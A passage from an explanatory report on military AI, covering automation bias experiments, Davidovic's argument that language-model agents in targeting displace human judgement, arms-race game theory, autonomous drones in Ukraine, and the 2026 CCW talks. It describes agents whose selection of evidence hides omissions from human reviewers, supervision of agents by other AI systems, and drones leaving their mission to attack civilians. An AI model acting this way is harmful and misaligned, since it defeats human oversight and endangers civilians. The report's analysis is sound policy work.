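This is encouraging for armed forces, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, but their data do not establish that. When they compared the two groups statistically, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict errors. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds against 52% for the public. Guessing would score about 50%, so many members of the public may have had good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for course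 credit, and the result may not apply to exhausted officers with hundreds of files to read. The comparison group had also done the task three years before the cadets.

The experiment also covered only one kind of automation bias, acting on bad advice. Another is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as some Maven users reportedly did before the Minab strike.

### Advice about how many civilians to risk

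People also take advice on questions that have no checkable answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work in a command simulation for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose from five options in an imaginary war, trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed it again.

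Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human, almost the same share. So the cadets seem to have been responding to advice in general and not to any special authority of machines. Every cadet received advice, so the study cannot show how many would have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. But it is a reason to doubt that software will supply only facts and leave the value judgements to people. If a system recommends a particular balance between soldiers and civilians, some officers will probably adopt it.

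An AI system may continue to influence people's judgement after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later classified images without help. An officer who has spent a year reviewing a system's target recommendations may therefore be a less independent check on it than a newcomer.

### Rejecting good advice

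People can also die when operators wrongly distrust a machine. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a machine's good advice.

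The West Point study classed 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's as rejections of correct advice, but this count appears to include participants who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the figures would otherwise mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count is therefore not a reliable measure of how often people ignored good advice, or evidence that aversion is far more common than automation bias.

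The response to the Patriot shootdowns shows that distrust can also go too far. After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily no more missiles came. Hawley supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, because people could let missiles through by intervening too much.

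Good judgement therefore means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so a high rejection rate is no better evidence of good judgement than a high approval rate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their training, doctrine and procedures can either build in automation bias or reduce it.

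### When software chooses the evidence

All these experiments rest on the assumption that a person receives a recommendation and can compare it with something. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that newer software, agents built on language models, undermines that assumption. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and tries again. A commander might tell it that one of several trucks holds a hostage and ask which. The agent could search every camera feed, find a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and identify the most likely truck.

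Davidovic is mainly concerned with AI agents that merge battlefield data and manage operations. It is unclear how far armed forces already use them, but the Pentagon promised in its January 2026 AI strategy to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful and also displace human judgement.

| Feature | Example of what an agent can do | What people may lose |
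|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another drone to look again without asking anyone | The decision about when the evidence is good enough |
| Interpretation | Reconcile a video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a "small convoy" | A clear view of how the evidence led to the conclusion |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Break an order to control an area of sky into smaller tasks and reorder them | Confidence that the plan still matches the commander's intent |
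| Dynamic memory | Treat a quiet sector as dangerous because a similar pattern came before an ambush | A way to tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake |

The argument from these features runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever else human judgement requires, it must be a key part of the ordinary explanation of why an attack happened.
2. The selection and interpretation of data largely explain why one target was hit and not another.
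3. When an agent does that work, the initiative and the interpretation are the agent's.
4. The human approval then explains too little to count as human judgement in that part of the targeting cycle.

Davidovic uses an analogy to answer the objection that a person still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor decides to bring charges, but the officer's choice of evidence explains why an innocent person was charged.

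The analogy identifies a real weakness in human review. Checking what is on the screen can reveal that the agent misread the evidence, but not that it left some out. An officer could examine the frames showing the blue clothing in a minute, without repeating the whole search, but could not tell that the agent had omitted a frame in which the hostage climbs down from the truck.

Human analysts also leave things out, but their omissions are human judgements that help to explain the result, so Davidovic's test still distinguishes them from an agent's. The test's answer depends on what is being explained. If a commander orders attacks on missile launchers, that order explains why launchers were hit, while the agent's work explains why it was this launcher, or a lorry that resembled one. Her conclusion is most convincing about individual targets, and when the approving officer sees only the agent's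 summary. If the officer can search the original images and sometimes rejects targets as a result, the officer's judgement still explains a good deal of the outcome.

She also argues that an agent makes too many decisions too quickly for people to supervise it as it works, so another AI system would have to do so. People would then be judging whether the supervising system worked properly rather than whether to attack a particular building.

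### Is judgement in design, testing and planning enough?

A third objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when engineers choose the data and limits, testers measure the errors, and commanders decide where and when to use the system. In talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), some decisions made before a weapon's deployment already count as human judgement. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, but argues that when their decisions are too far removed from the outcome, their intentions no longer explain it. The designers of an AI agent can be that far removed if the agent rewrites its own plan and draws on a changing memory.

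The Patriot missile system provides evidence for both sides. Against ballistic missiles, people made most of the important judgements before the launch. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Crews would not have had time to work out each interception themselves.

The same reliance on earlier decisions contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered many types from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. It was a sensible design there because there was much less to confuse the system, but it was dangerous in Patriot.

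A defender of early judgement could argue, with some justification, that better decisions would have saved the aircraft. Hawley had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, and operational tests after the 1991 Gulf War produced some of the same kinds of incident. But this makes early judgement a demanding safeguard, because someone has to revisit the old assumptions before each new war and have the authority to change the system or keep it out of use.

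Agents make that harder because they may treat two similar scenes differently depending on what they remember, and testers cannot try every possible history. Patriot's criteria were fixed, so the inquiry could identify which ones the Tornado had matched. Tests can still show how often an agent makes mistakes in realistic conditions, and a low enough rate may be all that safety requires. But testers cannot weigh the expected civilian deaths in a particular strike against an advantage that depends on tomorrow's plan. Judgement in design and testing is therefore a better substitute for human review when the purpose is to prevent errors in a narrow and stable task than when it is to decide whether a particular attack is justified.

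States could ban agents based on language models from merging data and managing battles, but Davidovic considers this unrealistic because armed forces are already buying and testing them. She would prefer that states stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard wherever it has no real effect, and rely more on testing, on built-in limits that no language model interprets, and on rules for how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She calls approval without influence "window dressing" and fears that it distracts governments from measures that would work. However, a government in a hurry could cite her proposal to abolish reviews that do catch some errors.

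## How does technological competition push states away from restraint?

A government can want its officers to study every target and still buy software that leaves them no time to do so, because it fears that a rival will buy it first. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine came close to describing this position at the United Nations on 23 September 2026. According to Главком's *Зеленський заявив, що війну треба завершити до втручання штучного інтелекту*, he said that AI might start making battlefield decisions as early as 2027, and he called for slower development of weapons designed to harm people. Ukraine meanwhile builds millions of drones a year and is giving more and more of them AI guidance.

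### The security dilemma

Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains it by comparing states with householders. A householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe, but the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended. With no world government to protect them, those countries had a reason to build fleets of their own.

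Fast targeting can likewise serve defence or attack. Software that finds missile launchers within minutes helps a country destroy the launchers firing at its cities. It would also help an aggressor destroy a neighbour's launchers before the neighbour could use them, and the neighbour cannot tell which use is intended.

Suppose states A and B each have to choose between careful review, in which an officer examines the evidence for every target, and fast targeting, in which officers approve the software's proposals within seconds. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table shows both states' scores for each outcome, with A's first. Higher scores are better.

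| | B keeps careful review | B adopts fast targeting |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps careful review** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A adopts fast targeting** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. A state that speeds up alone gains a military edge but also pays for the system and makes more mistaken strikes, so its payoff is only 3. The worst outcome for a state is to be the slow side in a war against a fast one.

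If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will keep careful review, A's expected score from careful review is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4. Its expected score from fast targeting is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. A therefore chooses fast targeting, B reasons in the same way, and both score 2 when they could have had 4. With these numbers, careful review is the better choice only if A thinks the chance that B will keep it is more than two-thirds.

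Jervis takes this pattern from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters eat well only if everyone stays at their post, but each may leave to chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will. The problem is worse if speeding up alone brings a decisive advantage, with a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Fast targeting is then A's better choice whatever it expects B to do, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

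### What inspection and repeated dealings change

Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, and that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Inspection helps by giving warning. Suppose a timely warning would let A speed up too, so that it scored 2 instead of 0. If A is still 60% sure that B will stick to careful review, a one-in-four chance of such a warning makes careful review as good for A as fast targeting, and any higher chance makes it better.

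Repeated dealings can encourage restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. Assume the two states choose again every year, and if one is caught cheating, the other permanently adopts fast targeting. Each government gives each year 70% of the weight it gives the year before. Lasting restraint is then worth about 13.3 points to each state. A state that cheats and is caught after a year gets 5 points once and 2 a year from then on, worth about 9.7 in total. But if it can hide the cheating for four years, its total rises to about 14.3, more than it would get from lasting restraint.

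Repeated interaction therefore sustains restraint only if states notice violations reasonably soon. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, similarly stresses the ability to distinguish cooperation from defection. But even a perfect inspection today reveals little about what a new government will want in five years because, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The war in Ukraine supports this view. Russia invaded, so Ukraine is not mistaken in seeing it as a threat, and both armies adopt AI mainly to win a war they are already fighting. The table fits the United States and China better, since they are not at war and each must guess the other's plans.

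### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos and submarines, partly from satellite photographs, but autonomy is mostly software. An inspector might confirm that a drone attacks only targets its operator has selected. The next day, an update could remove the need for operator selection across the whole fleet without any visible change to the hardware.

Something similar may already have happened in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, after being switched to "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that ten quadcopters took part and quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything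 will be dead." The public did not hear of the test until two years later.

Even wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that operators sent the drone to the petrol station but that it picked its own target on arrival. It was apparently looking for propane tanks and hit a building on the way to them.

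Ukrainian specialists noticed that such drones had no antenna for remote control. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this would not prove that a drone had chosen its target, because it could have been following a programmed route. Better evidence came from an unencrypted computer module containing pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain objects. If the Russians had encrypted the module, it might still be unclear whether the drone had chosen its target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies do encrypt their modules so that Russia cannot copy them. They would have the same reason to keep the code from inspectors, who might pass on what they learned.

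Limits on hardware would not help much either. The module was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told the newspaper that it does not sell the computers in Russia but cannot track each one after resale. Ukrainian firms sell autonomy as small add-on modules that fit many kinds of drone, so a treaty inspector could count every drone and still miss the modules that would make them autonomous.

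### Jamming and the last 500 metres

Jamming has probably contributed more than any strategy paper to the use of AI in small weapons. It is the main reason for "last mile" autonomy, which lets a drone finish its attack after losing its radio link.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it towards an old car and selected the car on his screen. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone followed the car by itself. Its computer can take over for the last 500 metres of a flight.

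CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. The research drew on interviews with officers and manufacturers, and the standard of success was loose, since Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Even if the true gain is half as large, few armies would give it up during a war. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), AI guidance came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range strike drones in 2026.

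Russia responded to jamming in the same way. The Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, follows whatever moving, high-contrast object its operator has locked on to, without recognising what the object is. Russia launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Both countries also have drones that navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. Fakti.bg's *Flash* quotes a Ukrainian presidential adviser who says that such a system recently appeared on Russia's fast Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones.

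In all these cases a person can still choose the target, but Russia's V2U drone searches for targets and selects them itself. Ukrainian forces found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025, but not in those from October and November. Without a modem, the drone has no signal for the enemy to jam, and nobody can call it back.

Jamming makes full autonomy tempting but not necessary. In 2024 and early 2025, when AI guidance worked poorly, the Ukrainian and Russian armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, according to Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The cable cannot be jammed and keeps the pilot in control to the end, though its weight reduces the drone's range and payload. A drone that locks on to a target its pilot has chosen is also largely protected from jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots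 don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who calls this "task-level autonomy". Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, judges that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military.

### Speed, and the people who sell it

Some attacks do come too fast for people to respond. In late summer 2026 Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones at Kyiv, and most of Ukraine's interceptor drones were too slow to catch them. The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* reports that Ukraine installed twelve machine-gun turrets that use AI to aim, and that by 5 October they had shot down their first jet drones. These turrets fire at uncrewed aircraft, so they raise few of the objections to automated killing.

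Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that Russian systems could decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days. If Ukraine refused to use AI for decisions in its own defence, he said, "we've lost". He also said AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective".

Azhnyuk's country is fighting for survival, but he also sells the product. The hit rates CSIS collected imply three to eight times as many hits per drone launched. But they measure how well a drone reaches a target, so they are not evidence that software should choose the target. Deciding in microseconds matters against an incoming missile, but much less against a supply truck that a drone has watched for five minutes.

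### The US strategy of January 2026

The American AI strategy calls for speed in almost everything the armed forces do. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered simulations and office software as well as AI agents for the kill chain. The department describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", concludes that "speed wins", and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

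The memorandum requires officials to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and to report every month on how fast the main projects are moving. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use", the demand behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

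The memorandum's public text does not tell anyone to remove people from decisions about attacks, but it does not mention human judgement or civilian harm either. If officers have only seconds to review each target, much of the protection against mistaken attacks has to come from testing beforehand, and 30 days is a short time to find out how a new model behaves in a targeting system. Patriot's designers had years to test their system, and its crews still shot down friendly aircraft.

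The risk comparison might be right for some uses, such as defending a ship against missiles, but the memorandum offers no evidence for it and applies it to every project. It also leaves open what rivals would do if the United States moved more slowly.

### China's position

China has expressed a similar fear as a country trying to catch up. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that war was moving towards "intelligent" forms, meaning ones that depend on AI. It warned of technological surprise and a widening gap, and admitted China's forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

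China also presents itself as a supporter of limits. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged states, and major powers in particular, to act prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. In 2018 it told the CCW talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban developing them, and its working paper that year defined them by five features:

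- The weapon carries a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It keeps learning, and can expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

Hardly any weapon an army would want has all five. The Zaporizhzhia drone probably does not, because it searched for particular objects and nothing suggests it kept learning. China could support this ban and still build almost everything that worries its critics. A defender could reply that even a narrow ban would be a start, and that the United States has opposed any new binding treaty.

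American and Chinese government documents give each side a reason to hurry. Chinese planners read that Washington wants "Military AI Dominance", and American planners read that China is speeding up work on unmanned weapons while proposing a ban that would cover few of them. Neither side can reliably check what the other's software does, so both are likely to plan for the worst.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

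Treaties on other weapons show that restraint can either survive this kind of pressure or fail under it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines had more than 160 members, but Russia never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* attributes the European withdrawals to Russian threats.

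For years, these five countries accepted that Russia had mines and they did not. In the payoff table, they had chosen restraint and their neighbour had not, which they could live with while an invasion seemed unlikely. After Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, this arrangement looked far more dangerous. Russia had broken no promise about mines, so better inspection would have made no difference. Fear did not affect every neighbour equally, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty.

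The ban on blinding lasers has lasted better. In 1995 the members of the CCW agreed a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such weapons widely, although a Chinese state company was already offering one for sale and the US Army had been developing another. China and the United States joined later, and no major army has openly fielded a blinding laser since.

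The protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, but it is weak evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons could do without them. States gave up very little under the protocol. They kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people, and soldiers can usually be stopped without blinding them. Violations would also have left evidence, because doctors would soon have noticed many soldiers with the same eye burns. States would give up more by banning autonomous weapons, since AI guidance is useful every day in Ukraine. Violations would also be harder to detect from injuries, because a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as one killed by a piloted drone.

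A ban therefore has better prospects if it covers weapons that armies can do without and whose effects are easy to recognise. Armies might be able to do without autonomous weapons that target people, if pilots can do the job nearly as well with fibre-optic cables or by locking on to targets. But the effects of these autonomous weapons would still not be easy to recognise.

### Weapons their owners cannot trust

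Armies also have selfish reasons for restraint, because commanders want weapons to hit their intended targets. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and began to attack the group instead of their original target.

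Such failures lower the reward for adopting a weapon first. They restrain an army most when its own side suffers, as when Patriot shot down a British jet, and much less when the victims are foreign civilians. CSIS notes that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. Faults may also delay autonomy without preventing it, since the AI guidance that disappointed both armies in early 2025 was in wide use a year later.

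### Escalation by machine

Speed can also start fights that nobody wants. In a hypothetical case, two rivals each have an automatic coastal defence system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of mistaking something harmless for an attack and opening fire. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them fires by mistake is about 52%. If officers have time to stop nine out of ten of these mistakes, the chance falls to about 7%. Without that time, the second system might return fire before anyone on either side realises that the first shot was an error.

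A government that takes this seriously will place less value on the outcome in which both sides have fast systems, and may prefer a slower system even if its rival speeds up. But Jervis argues that once a clash becomes the worst outcome for both states, each can gain by convincing the other that it will never back down, as in the game of Chicken. One way to do this is to announce that retaliation is automatic, so fear of escalation can encourage automation that makes escalation more likely.

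### Talking up a race

Talk of a race can help cause one. Jervis observes that in the stag hunt, a hunter who openly doubts the others makes them more likely to desert, which gives him more reason to desert too. Under the payoffs in the table, a Chinese planner who is 70% sure that the United States will show restraint should also choose restraint. If an American strategy announcing that "speed wins" lowers that confidence to 60%, the planner should speed up, even though no weapon has changed.

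People who expect a race can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. The author never considered that neither might. Azhnyuk's warning leaves out the same possibility, as does the remark in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* that Ukraine "must not let the Russians lead this race".

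The omission is easier to excuse in Ukraine, where Russia already uses these weapons and is not offering mutual restraint. Jervis also warns against the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s when they believed Hitler's grievances were limited. Softer language about drones would not protect Ukraine from Russia. The United States and China have more to gain from softer language because neither can inspect the other's software, so each has to judge the other largely by what it says.

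## How does sovereignty limit outside rules on weapons?

Some governments would resist limits on their weapons even if they feared no rival, because they object to anyone else setting those limits. They appeal to sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs without outside control. In disputes over military AI, governments use the word for three different claims:

- A state may choose its own means of defence.
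- Only rules that a state has accepted can bind it.
- A state's suppliers may not dictate how it uses their products, as long as the use is lawful.

A government can hold one of these views without the others. It might sign a treaty banning autonomous weapons and still refuse to let a software company impose the same ban by contract. In the 2026 talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), states argued about the choice of weapons and about consent to rules. The claim about suppliers reached American courts the same year, in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon.

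### The freedom to choose weapons

In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a sovereign state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted that rule. A country may therefore build any number of drones unless it has accepted a limit.

That freedom does not cover every weapon or every use. An attack on civilians is illegal whatever the attacker's reasons for owning the weapon. The *Rolling text* (2025), by the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), is the main draft in the CCW talks. It repeats the old principle that the right to choose means of warfare "is not unlimited". Russia, which opposes new restrictions, accepts that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI. The disagreement is over who decides what the law requires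 of a particular weapon.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that he saw no convincing case for new limits on autonomous weapons and expected them to reduce the harm done in war, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He agreed that human control helps to ensure that these weapons comply with the law, but said that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. On that view, a state could say that a drone was under human control because an officer had chosen its search area, even if nobody could call it back, so a rule requiring human control would restrain only the states that wanted to be restrained.

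India made a milder version of the argument. Its ambassador said that states live in "different security realities", that rules should not impede legitimate research, and that states should avoid stigmatising new technology. A country under daily missile attack, for example, does have more use for automatic air defences than one with peaceful neighbours.

A state's weapons can affect people in other countries. If a drone crosses a border and mistakes a bus for an army truck, it endangers passengers in another sovereign state. The argument that a state should be free to choose its own means of defence is therefore most persuasive for systems that shoot down missiles over its own territory, and least persuasive for weapons that search for people in another country.

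### How the draft changed before its adoption

The convention has 128 parties. Between 2024 and 2026 its expert group held 30 days of formal meetings on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised its working draft, known as the rolling text.

The December 2025 version covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use of such weapons to comply with international law. States were to provide this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and by making sure the weapon could be deactivated in time.

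"Context-appropriate" allowed supervision to vary, so that a naval gun firing at missiles would not need the same oversight as a drone hunting soldiers in a town. The United States still objected to the phrase in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. US delegates said that it was new, that humanitarian law did not require it, and that combining judgement and control in one standard would leave more room for different interpretations. The last point has some force, since an officer can control a weapon without any basis for judgement, and a state could claim to meet the combined standard while providing only one of the two.

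The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch lists several provisions that were dropped because certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes. The table uses that list and delegates' statements to compare earlier drafts with the outcome.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
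| Relevant law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" from it | Removed |
| Stage covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Understanding the weapon | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | References removed |
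| Weapons that alter their own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Left for later work, according to France |

Removing predictability and explainability is more serious than changing the word order. Greece preferred the original order of "human judgement and control", but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. ICRC (2026) had told the group that predictability and explainability requirements, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing law against indiscriminate attacks into practice. An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little basis for judging whether to use it.

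Limiting the report to humanitarian law leaves out human rights law, which governs most policing. This omission does not change the law. States had affirmed in the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (1 December 2025) that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons.

The chair deleted the paragraph on making unlawful weapons because of a dispute over one verb, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. The chair left the matter to any future negotiations. Cuba said that most delegations in the room had supported the paragraph, and Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines also regretted its loss.

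### What the experts did agree

The adopted report still contains a description of autonomous weapons, which states had failed to agree on for years. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of the description before the report was adopted. The description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended, so a state could not exclude a weapon simply by calling it a defensive system or an operator's aid.

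The chair also distinguished between planning an attack on a particular enemy formation and giving the weapon a category of targets and letting it find examples. The weapon clearly fits the description only in the second case. In the farmhouse example, the drone sent to attack any enemy soldier in the area would count as autonomous, while the one carrying a photograph of a particular man might not.

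Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, says the report was significantly watered down but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the agreement on core elements no minor feat. The United States praised the paragraphs explaining why control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law. This was a notable change from 2025, though by then the US had helped remove much of the text that would have made those ideas more specific.

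### Agreeing to a text without accepting a new rule

Hours before the report was adopted without a vote, Türkiye's delegate explained what the country's agreement would mean, saying that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). The delegate added that these references did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the word "must" in the text only restated duties a state already had. Türkiye has not joined the First Additional Protocol, so it did not want the report to apply that treaty's rules to it indirectly.

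Türkiye was also guarding against new customary law, which develops from what states do and what they accept as law. Many lawyers think a state can avoid being bound by an emerging customary rule if it objects consistently. Türkiye therefore put on record that joining the consensus did not mean acknowledging the text as settled custom. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

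Türkiye is right that the report creates no new obligations. Panama, which wants a treaty, agreed that the report's elements are not binding. But existing law still applies under Türkiye's reading. If an army needs human judgement to tell whether an attack would be proportionate, attacking without it may already be illegal. Türkiye does avoid a shared standard for how much judgement is enough, which other states could use to show that Türkiye has fallen short.

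### The word "negotiate"

The expert group left the decision about its future to the convention's Review Conference in November. Austria, Switzerland and South Africa wanted that conference to authorise negotiations. Switzerland sought a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. India wanted more time to deliberate, and China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. The United States said the work would need several years, more meetings and perhaps subgroups on legal and technical questions.

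Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed opening negotiations. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules and, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Stanciuc (2026) says in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

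The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. A News reports that the experts may recommend a legal form for it, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one immediately.

### Consent and the power to block

Russia's conduct went beyond the claim that a state is bound only by rules it accepts. Because the conference decides by consensus, Russia's objection prevented willing states from negotiating with one another in that forum. Each protocol to the convention binds only the states that separately agree to it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then refused to join, as it did with the landmine treaty.

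Those states can negotiate elsewhere, but several governments discourage this. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India opposes parallel sets of rules. South Africa supports a treaty but also warns against moving the talks. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. Supporters of negotiations have that majority, but they would still need agreement at the conference.

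The best argument for requiring consensus is that a treaty without the main military powers would mostly restrain countries that have few autonomous weapons. South Korea argued that all major states must take part for the work to be practical and effective. Whether this justifies a veto depends on the treaty's purpose. A treaty without Russia and the United States would do little directly to restrain them, but a treaty among willing states could do much to stop these weapons spreading to dozens of other armies.

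### How many states want limits?

Published counts of supporters range from 42 to 163 because they refer to different dates and commitments. Most of these counts come from two documents by the main campaign for a treaty, Stop Killer Robots (2025) and Stop Killer Robots (2026).

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating on the basis of the rolling text |
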